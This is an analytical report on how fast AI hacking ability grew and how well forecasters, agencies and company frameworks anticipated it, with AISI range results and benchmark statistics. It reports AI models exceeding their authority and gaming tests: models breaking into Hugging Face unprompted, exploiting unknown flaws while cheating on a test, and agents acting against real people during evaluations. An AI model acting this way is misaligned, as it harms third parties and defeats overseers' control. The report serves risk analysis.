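AISI then built Zero Energy, a range that was meant to last. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices. Most importantly, it has no planted route in, unlike The Last Ones, so an agent had to find one that the builders didn't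 know about.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had taken over the network in every completed run. Constantin gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

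The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is consistent with a true success rate above about 78 percent, so an attacker using it would rarely need a second run on this network.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though it could consistently complete The Last Ones. It could already sustain a long attack, so length alone can't explain the failure. The new range also required finding weaknesses in a network that specialists had tried to secure. AISI reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its ranges before.

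That description fits insight better than blind repetition. Working on one target for fifteen hours also takes a lot of persistence, and the models could fail at individual steps without ending the run. But the two Astra models didn't need many separate attempts to succeed once by luck. An explanation based mainly on breadth and repeated attempts is no longer adequate for frontier models at the end of 2026.

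The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. How much the error mattered depends on whether the models could have gained that access by themselves. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect what the models do in public use. The safeguards affect who can use the models' hacking ability but don't remove it.

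The lack of defenders is the larger difference from a real network. Irregular's results on evasion suggest that people monitoring a network might stop many of the attacks that succeeded on Zero Energy. But they would help little if they didn't notice an intruder for 15 hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

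### Attacks on real systems

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of their operations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was more sophisticated. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities while trying to cheat on a test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, though AISI found no resulting harm.

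Criminals' use of AI still looks much more like a search for easy targets. In September, Martin reported that software makers were publishing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but the agency said AI was making them faster and more persistent and letting them work at a larger scale, often with cheap models that anyone can download.

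## Forecasts that can be scored

AISI's staff expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, but they published no date or probability, so nobody can measure their error. Testing the yardstick claim requires written forecasts with a number and a deadline. The best collection comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, it asked people what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. One question was about Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

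### Who the forecasters were

The survey had 421 respondents, of whom 345 answered the Cybench question. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73 percent of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

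These respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so general doubts about AI can't explain a low forecast from them. But the organisers asked about their experience in AI but not security, and many may have known little about elite hackers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what security professionals expected.

### How large the Cybench miss was

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score at the time was 35 percent. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 percent, and the outcome was 82 percent. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this result came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up.

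The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, but percentage points are misleading near a ceiling. A model that solves 35 percent of the tasks has 65 points left to gain, while one that solves 82 percent has only 18. It is fairer to compare the odds, meaning the number of tasks a model solves for each one it fails. The odds are 0.54 at 35 percent, 1.63 at 62 percent, and 4.56 at 82 percent. The median forecast therefore implied that the odds would triple, but they rose more than eightfold.

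Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these ratios into gains that can be added and subtracted:

Forecast gain: ln(0.62/0.38) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 1.11

Actual gain: ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 2.14

By this measure, forecasters expected about half the progress that occurred. They missed by 1.03, the difference between the two gains. The table compares this miss with those on the survey's other benchmarks. A positive number means that models did better than the median forecast.

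| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | not a percentage |

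Two benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open.

The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, nearly twice the next largest. With only five benchmarks, though, an error of this size in one field could be bad luck. Most respondents also hadn't ruled out the result. Of the 130 people who gave a valid 80 percent range for Cybench, 70 percent gave a range that included the true score, compared with 86 or 87 percent for three of the other benchmarks and 76.5 percent for FrontierMath.

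Forecasters did worse on a question about AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the forecasters' ranges included that figure.

Eight early forecasters on the public platform Metaculus also answered *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their combined median was 70.3 percent, and they gave slightly less than a one in four chance to a score of at least 82 percent. Their forecast was closer to the actual score than the survey's, but eight people are too few to show that the platform's users forecast better.

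### An outdated starting score

Part of the Cybench miss came from a mistake in the question. The US government's AI safety institute had already recorded a score of 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know this when they told respondents that the record was 35 percent.

If respondents had expected the odds to triple from the correct starting score, the median forecast would have been about 71 percent. The outdated score could therefore explain about two fifths of the miss, measured in log-odds. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the number they were given, but some probably knew about o1's result or guessed that the record was out of date. The revenue question also gave an outdated figure for OpenAI, from August 2024.

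Forecasts for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, show how much a new result can help forecasters. The organisers quoted three Fields Medal winners who called its problems exceptionally challenging. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24 percent. o3 then scored about 24 percent, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The median of all the forecasts was almost exactly right.

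Nobody had publicly tested o3 on Cybench, and respondents lacked the results available by May 2025 from OpenAI's own set of professional capture-the-flag tasks. On those tasks, o1 solved 23 percent, o3 58 percent and the research agent Deep Research 70 percent. Forecasters seem to have been too cautious about both hacking and mathematics at first, but new evidence arrived in time to correct only the mathematics forecast. Their initial caution in both fields counts against an explanation that applies only to hackers. It leaves open a broader version of the yardstick claim, that people expect AI to struggle with anything that is hard for distinguished experts.

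### The reasons people wrote down

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suggested two main reasons why the forecasts were low. Some people didn't extrapolate the trend in scores and said the tasks looked hard. Others expected AI companies to keep high scores to themselves, because a high score would suggest a model was good at cyberattacks and would bring the company more scrutiny.

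Of the two reasons, only the remark that the tasks looked hard fits the idea that apparent difficulty misled respondents. Neither mentions elite hackers. The survey did list the fastest teams' solving times, including almost 25 hours for one of its two sample tasks, so respondents who called the tasks hard may have been thinking of those teams. But this is a guess, and only a small, self-selected minority of respondents wrote explanations.

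Extrapolating from earlier results would have given a higher number than the median forecast, and the actual score fell between the two. When Cybench appeared in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5 percent of the tasks. The organisers' figure of 35 percent came about four months later, a gain of 0.93 in log-odds. At that pace the score would have passed 90 percent by the end of 2025, so the median forecast implied that progress would slow to little more than a third of its recent speed. Two results, possibly from different test set-ups, are a poor basis for a trend, and a sensible forecaster would have expected some slowing.

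Expecting companies to withhold scores is a different mistake from underestimating AI's ability. The question asked for the best reported score, so a respondent who expected withholding could have believed that models would solve 80 percent of the tasks and still have forecast 60 percent. The median forecast may therefore understate how capable respondents thought AI would be.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid AI progress, predicted Cybench results particularly well relative to other forecasters, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But they lost points by expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. They probably did well on Cybench because they expected fast progress everywhere, and cybersecurity happened to be where progress was fastest.

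### OpenAI's cyber risk level

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, which then had four levels, from low to critical. Epoch AI gives the cybersecurity rating at the time as low. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would report a rating of medium or higher by the end of 2025. OpenAI did so within a few months, when it rated Deep Research medium.

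Forecasters gave this outcome a 60 percent chance, and it happened. One result can't show whether 60 percent was too low, because events with a 60 percent chance should happen more often than not. Forecasters also gave model autonomy a 65 percent chance of rising to medium, and it did.

Respondents did worst on OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave a 30 percent chance that it would rise from medium to high, and Epoch AI counts it as having risen, although OpenAI had changed its categories in the meantime. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but they gave too little weight to the rating's other condition, that a model could help people with basic training make a known kind of weapon.

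That mistake resembles the one in the yardstick claim. Respondents thought about what only the best experts could do and overlooked the damage a model could do with established methods. It is the survey's clearest example of this reasoning, though it comes from biology rather than cybersecurity.

### AI 2027's hacking horizon

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly surpass humans. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) explains the numbers behind the scenario's account of hacking. He defines a model as having a hacking horizon of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that a top professional team of five would need time T to complete, while matching the team on time or cost.

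The table gives his forecasts for the leading American company in the scenario.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours |

Dean projected the Cybench scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to earlier results, then converted the scores into horizons using the fastest human teams' times. The hardest Cybench task took 25 hours, but competition organisers choose problems they know can be solved. Dean assumed that a team working on a real target would typically try about five approaches before one worked. He therefore divided the times by five, so a perfect Cybench score corresponds to a horizon of five hours. He had no security data beyond that point, and he based the later horizons on the scenario's assumptions about how much AI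 would speed up AI research.

His forecast of 80 percent for December 2025 was close to the outcome of 82, but he was forecasting the best unreleased model and allowed it ten attempts per task, with feedback after each. These conditions raise a score, so his 80 percent was a more cautious forecast than 80 percent in the survey. The perfect score he expected by December 2026 also came early, with Mythos Preview.

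The horizon itself is harder to score because nobody has timed top five-person teams on a broad set of hacking tasks. The nearest substitute is the Lyptus study's horizon for the best models of early 2026, which Import AI (2026) gives as 3.2 hours of one expert's time. Dean's forecast of fifty minutes for a five-person team equals about four person-hours, so it was in the right range. However, the Lyptus figure depends heavily on the token limit, and five top hackers may achieve much more in an hour than five ordinary professionals.

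Dean used the most demanding human standard of any forecast in this section, yet his Cybench forecast was higher than the survey's median. He had the advantage of writing about three months after the survey closed. Even so, a forecaster can measure AI against elite hackers and still expect much of it, because the assumed speed of progress matters more than the choice of standard.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5 percent. The assessment gives no grade for Cybench and describes hacking ability only in words, calling models very strong at assisting people but leaving open how good they were on their own.

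One of the scenario's qualitative predictions was that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. This held up well, and Carlini and colleagues later attributed Mythos Preview's exploit writing to the same sort of general improvement.

### Security experts and superforecasters

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecasts the number of new CVEs, which are entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026).

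Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calls FIRST's forecast badly wrong because the catalogue gained 20,293 entries from January to April, 46 percent more than expected. But Gamblin gives FIRST's forecast for the year as 43,757 entries, while SecureWorld reported a median of 59,427. At the January-to-April rate, the year would end with about 61,000 entries, very close to SecureWorld's figure, so whether the forecast missed depends on which figure is FIRST's.

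Either way, the total is weak evidence about AI. Gamblin traces most of the excess to two organisations cataloguing more flaws, many of them old. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published 4,313 entries in those months, up from 785 a year earlier. Flaws found by AI made up less than 1 percent of the total. A forecaster could predict the catalogue's size correctly and still miss the sharp rise in serious flaws at Anthropic's partners, because a few hundred important entries barely change a total in the tens of thousands.

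Dean also polled security professionals at two workshops, and they gave some of their answers in terms of his hacking horizon. In January 2025 about ten of them considered an AI running in a data centre built to withstand most state-sponsored attacks. They estimated that it would need a horizon of about 270 days to find exploits in its own server and take control of it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had far shorter measured horizons. The estimate may have been far too high, but the incident doesn't show that it was, because Hugging Face was probably an easier target than the imagined data centre.

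Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have made predictions about cyber harm that have not yet come due. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed superforecasters and AI experts on the likelihood of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70 percent chance by 2050, and the median AI expert 62 percent. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often.

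The experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026 they expected $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The first figures will be published soon, but nobody will know until 2030 which forecast applied. Many of them expected AI to raise losses mainly through deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, so the totals will be poor evidence about hacking.

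The same panel also greatly underestimated AI's performance in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard coding problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent batch. The 2026 forecast was too low by 1.11 in log-odds, slightly more than the error on Cybench. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but underestimates of this size are evidently not limited to cybersecurity.

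Superforecasters' general skill may not carry over to technical questions about hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether they can usefully estimate how much an AI model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

### When extrapolation was also too slow

In cybersecurity, even people who simply extended measured trends often underestimated AI progress, which suggests that the main problem wasn't assuming that tasks hard for humans would be hard for AI. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and how newer models then beat that trend too. The revision raised the implied annual growth from a factor of 2.8 to almost 6. AISI had some of the best data available and didn't need to guess what elite hackers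 could do.

Meserole argues that the latest models' cyber ability was predictable because it is in line with long-term trends. The main example is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which used models' release dates to predict a general skill rating, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. It predicted a score of 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. This was a good forecast, if a little high by the AI Digest survey's count. But it concerns ordinary programming, so it can't show that hacking ability followed its own trend, and Mythos Preview is well above that trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

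Epoch AI made a more limited case for predictability after the Hugging Face break-in. It argued that expert assessments and benchmark results had shown that models could carry out such an attack, even if nobody could have foreseen the details. Most of those results were only a few months old, so although they gave some warning of what models could do in July 2026, they don't show that anyone could have predicted it in 2024.

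### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters erred in both directions, and some expected too much. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. The median respondent overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

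Predictions that AI will soon cause a wave of attacks, such as the fears of mass attacks after PHP2Shell, are hard to score because they rarely include a number and a date. Most people who forecast AI capabilities expected them later than they arrived, but those who expected harm to follow quickly from capability were too early. Forecasters need to estimate what a model can do separately from how soon criminals will use it.

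AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on January 25, before Mythos Preview appeared, and its questions can't be resolved until the end of December. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. None of Cotra's own published forecasts for 2026 is about cybersecurity.

### No separate forecasts of discovery and exploitation

Almost none of these questions separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Solving a Cybench task often requires both, so a forecast of 62 percent could come from someone who expected AI to be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, or the reverse. OpenAI's rating and Dean's horizon also combine many skills. The CVE forecast covers only published flaws, but cataloguing affects it more than AI does.

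Two questions, if asked in December 2024, would have tested the yardstick claim much better. One is whether an AI system would lead a HackerOne reputation ranking by the end of 2025, as XBOW's did in June. The other is whether, by the same date, a public model would write exploits that escape the sandbox of Chrome's JavaScript engine, which even the public models of early 2026 almost never did on ExploitBench. A forecaster who compared AI with elite hackers would probably have thought both unlikely and been wrong only about the ranking. A forecaster who expected automated search to work would have thought the ranking likely and the exploits unlikely. The survey's respondents may have included many of both, but the two groups' Cybench forecasts would look the same.

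## Expert opinion, official assessments and safety thresholds

A numerical forecast is easy to score but doesn't show the forecaster's reasons. People who give their opinion in words usually explain it. If the prestige of elite hackers lowered expectations of AI, those explanations should reflect it.

### What practitioners said in 2024 and 2025

The first reactions to Big Sleep's SQLite find in November 2024 were cautious. ITPro, in *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, told readers not to expect "game-changing AI bug hunting tools any time soon". It noted that Google's researchers called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for the target would do at least as well. The caution was excessive, since Claude Opus 4.6 found about 500 flaws fifteen months later. But the prestige of elite hackers doesn't explain it, because the researchers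 were comparing Big Sleep with a fuzzer.

In May 2025, Heelan described his experiment with o3 and wrote that the machines "aren't about to replace" expert vulnerability researchers and exploit developers. He expected models to make these people more productive, and he urged everyone in the field to start paying attention. In his view, earlier models had never lived up to the hype on real problems, and o3 was the first to give correct answers often enough to be worth an expert's time.

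By January 2026, Heelan's exploit-writing experiments on QuickJS had shifted his expectations about what AI would automate and how soon. He now thought people should prepare for automated exploit writing and intrusion, because preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than being caught unprepared.

Heelan's May 2025 statement was accurate about o3, which usually missed the flaw he tested it on and produced many more false reports than useful ones. The statement became outdated because models improved within a year. He had based it on o3's measured results and did not suggest that models would never reach expert skill.

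*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, went too far in the other direction. They wrote that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". Their evidence included XBOW's ranking and DARPA's contest. They described XBOW's roughly 1,000 reports as new vulnerabilities, although companies had accepted fewer than half. They also called the contest's 54 flaws new, although the organisers had planted them. Six months later, the best public models still almost never escaped the sandbox of Chrome's JavaScript engine. Schneier and his co-authors may have mistaken a high ranking and a large number of findings for elite skill.

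The same essay explains why elite hackers are a poor standard for judging danger. Schneier and his co-authors expected the most skilled people to remain better than AI for now, but they argued that AI could still be useful to attackers if it excelled in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

Neglected systems are another reason to doubt the elite standard. Many email servers, toys and internet-connected clocks run without security updates. By late 2025, some people were arguing that these systems were safe only because breaking into them wasn't worth anybody's time. Ptacek later made a similar argument about scarce attention. A mediocre AI hacker would remove that protection if it were cheap enough. If 2 percent of its attacks succeeded, attacking a million devices would produce 20,000 break-ins. The rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 fits this argument, since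 the attackers used cheap models and exploited no new weaknesses.

### Reasons for doubt

Some sceptics doubted that language models could analyse code at all. A reader named Ryan replied to Heelan's post that such models "understand nothing and do not reason", but only predict which characters come next. He thought it reckless for security professionals to rely on them for analysis. Heelan answered with his comparison between language models and fuzzers, and Ryan then agreed that models would have a place in bug finding.

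Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, made a similar objection to the October 2025 essay. He described AI hacking as a computer "doing by brute force already known attacks" and compared it to Second World War codebreaking machines, which took over tedious work while people did the reasoning. He expected this division of labour to last for the next few years.

Robinson's description is close to the search claim and fits XBOW's results well. It fits Mythos Preview, released six months later, much less well, because that model connected two harmless-looking errors in OpenBSD and wrote exploits for V8. Ryan and Robinson both doubted that a language model could do any original analysis. Neither based their argument on the difficulty of matching elite hackers.

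NCC Group, a security consultancy, gave a reason closer to the yardstick claim. It argued that models are only as good as their training data, and that defenders share what they know but "cutting-edge attack tools and techniques are not" shared. One of Ptacek's colleagues had raised a similar objection about undocumented techniques. Secrecy has mattered less than this argument implies, since Mythos Preview mostly used well-known techniques and also came up with an unpublished plan for one of its V8 exploits.

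### The NCSC's assessments

The NCSC expresses probability in words with fixed meanings, which makes its assessments easier to check. On the scale British government analysts share, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

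| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information on targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
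| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected vulnerability research, exploit writing and movement through networks to keep relying on human expertise, so any limited benefit from AI would go mostly to already capable attackers. Lindy Cameron, then the agency's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", according to DailyAI's *The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of AI cyber threats*.

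These judgements held up fairly well until the end of 2025. Models were still poor at exploiting well-defended software. The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage, which Anthropic disclosed that November, involved a Chinese hacking team rather than amateurs. However, the table has no separate row for discovering vulnerabilities, the task at which AI improved first.

The reasoning behind the assessment has proved less accurate. The NCSC thought sophisticated uses would depend on training AI with good exploit and malware data, which highly capable states might already have. The hacking team instead used a commercial model, and Mythos Preview later became good at writing exploits without any special training for it. The agency did state its main assumption, that there would be no major breakthrough in AI, and warned that such a breakthrough could change the outlook for zero-day exploits.

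The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The agency now considered it highly likely that the most significant AI-related cyber development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit writing. This forecast was correct, and the agency made it before XBOW topped HackerOne's US ranking and the curl project began receiving useful reports produced with AI tools.

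The NCSC also judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the closest real event. OpenAI's models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, and nobody had told them to attack the company. If that counts as an advanced attack, then something the NCSC had given about a 30 percent chance has happened. One such event doesn't show that the estimate was bad, and the agency had added that "technical surprise is likely".

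Another judgement in the same document looks worse. The NCSC wrote that in the near term only highly capable states, with enough money, data and expertise, could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Less than a year later, Anthropic engineers without security training were asking Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight. By December 2026, a successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy range typically cost $168. AI companies had supplied the money and expertise during training, so users no longer needed much of either. The remaining barrier for most attackers was the companies' safeguards and limits on access.

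The agency's public statements changed after Mythos Preview appeared. In May 2026 it told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the agency's director of operations, said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to find.

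New Zealand's NCSC was slower to recognise what other models could do. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, it acknowledged Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview could write exploits, but said that writing exploits with other leading models "is not an automated process". That was nearly true for browsers but false for smaller programs, since Heelan's agents had already written more than 40 exploits for QuickJS using two older models.

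### How companies define their highest cyber levels

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compared six members' definitions. The table gives each company's most demanding level, or all its criteria where it doesn't rank them.

| Company | What the model must be able to do |
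|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities, and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network unaided; or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders fix them; or cause widespread losses through fraud |
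| Microsoft | Help a beginner find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or help well-resourced experts use novel methods against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |

Elite hacking feats are prominent in these definitions but aren't the only criterion. OpenAI's level depends entirely on them, as does one of Meta's three criteria. Meta also counts fraud, which requires no exploits. Google's definition depends on harm, and a model can meet Microsoft's by making beginners dangerous.

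Nearly every company treats finding zero-days as a major marker, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it a notable jump from exploiting known weaknesses. AI systems did not develop in that order. Big Sleep found a zero-day in 2024, while most models still couldn't fully exploit known flaws in V8 in early 2026. Definitions of the marker usually also require a working exploit, which avoids some of this problem, and Big Sleep's find would not have met them.

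OpenAI's second-highest level, High, is closer to the search claim. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, described High in more demanding terms, as developing working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or giving real help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

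OpenAI has also changed its highest level, Critical. The first version of its framework, in December 2023, called for zero-day exploits in all software projects. A model that could break every program except one would not have met that condition, although it could still have qualified by devising novel attacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds "seem too high". The condition in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covers "many hardened real-world critical systems".

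OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated it when the company released Astra on September 3.

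The Hugging Face break-in happened during that interval, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Astra wasn't involved. If Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, which is possible, the break-in was compatible with the definition of High. But models below the framework's top level had still broken into a real company. Because that level was defined by what a model can do to the best-protected systems, it gave too little warning of what models might do to ordinary ones. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

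### The case for an elite standard

The best argument for judging AI by elite feats is that the worst attacks may require them. Stealing data from a hundred small firms causes a lot of harm, but the firms usually recover. Cutting power to a large region takes much more skill, because the attackers must get into a well-protected utility, stay hidden and learn how to control its equipment. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the best-resourced hackers may be able to do the greatest harm, even though the companies' frameworks mostly concern help for beginners.

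An elite standard also avoids triggering the highest danger level too early. If companies had set that level at the discovery of any zero-day, they might have restricted models in late 2024, when those models mainly helped defenders. Attacks did not rise much for more than a year afterwards.

However, an attack can be catastrophic even if some parts of it don't require elite skill. NotPetya, malware that the Forum cites as a precedent for catastrophic attacks, spread in 2017 partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. Specialists at the US National Security Agency had developed the exploit for this flaw, but after somebody leaked it, much less skilled people could use it. An AI system that is only good at exploiting N-days could therefore contribute to very serious attacks.

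Many small attacks can also do as much harm as one large attack. Suppose an elite attack has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, which makes its expected damage $10 million. A thousand attacks that each have a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 in damage have the same expected damage in total. An elite standard covers only the first kind. It makes sense for preventing disasters from which a country can't easily recover, but it is a poor measure of the total harm that AI may cause.

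### A panel that turned scores into risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate harm directly. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The scenario was a ransomware gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million, attacking companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues calculated the risk as

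expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the step before. AI could raise the risk through breadth, by increasing the number of attempts, or through skill, by making each attempt more likely to succeed.

The panel had to connect these factors to scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real flaws that had earned bounties. For each of five tasks from a benchmark, the experts imagined a model that could solve that task and all easier ones. They gave a best guess for a factor, such as the number of attempts, with a plausible range and their confidence in it. The full set was 50 estimates per expert.

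The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, and another gave the same estimate whatever the model could do. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. The human panel expected much larger increases in risk than these simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger, so its members were not especially dismissive of AI.

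In their explanations, several experts said that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits were the most time-consuming parts of an attack, and that AI could greatly shorten them. Others doubted that gangs would attack more often, since more attacks attract more police attention. Some thought the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation wasn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

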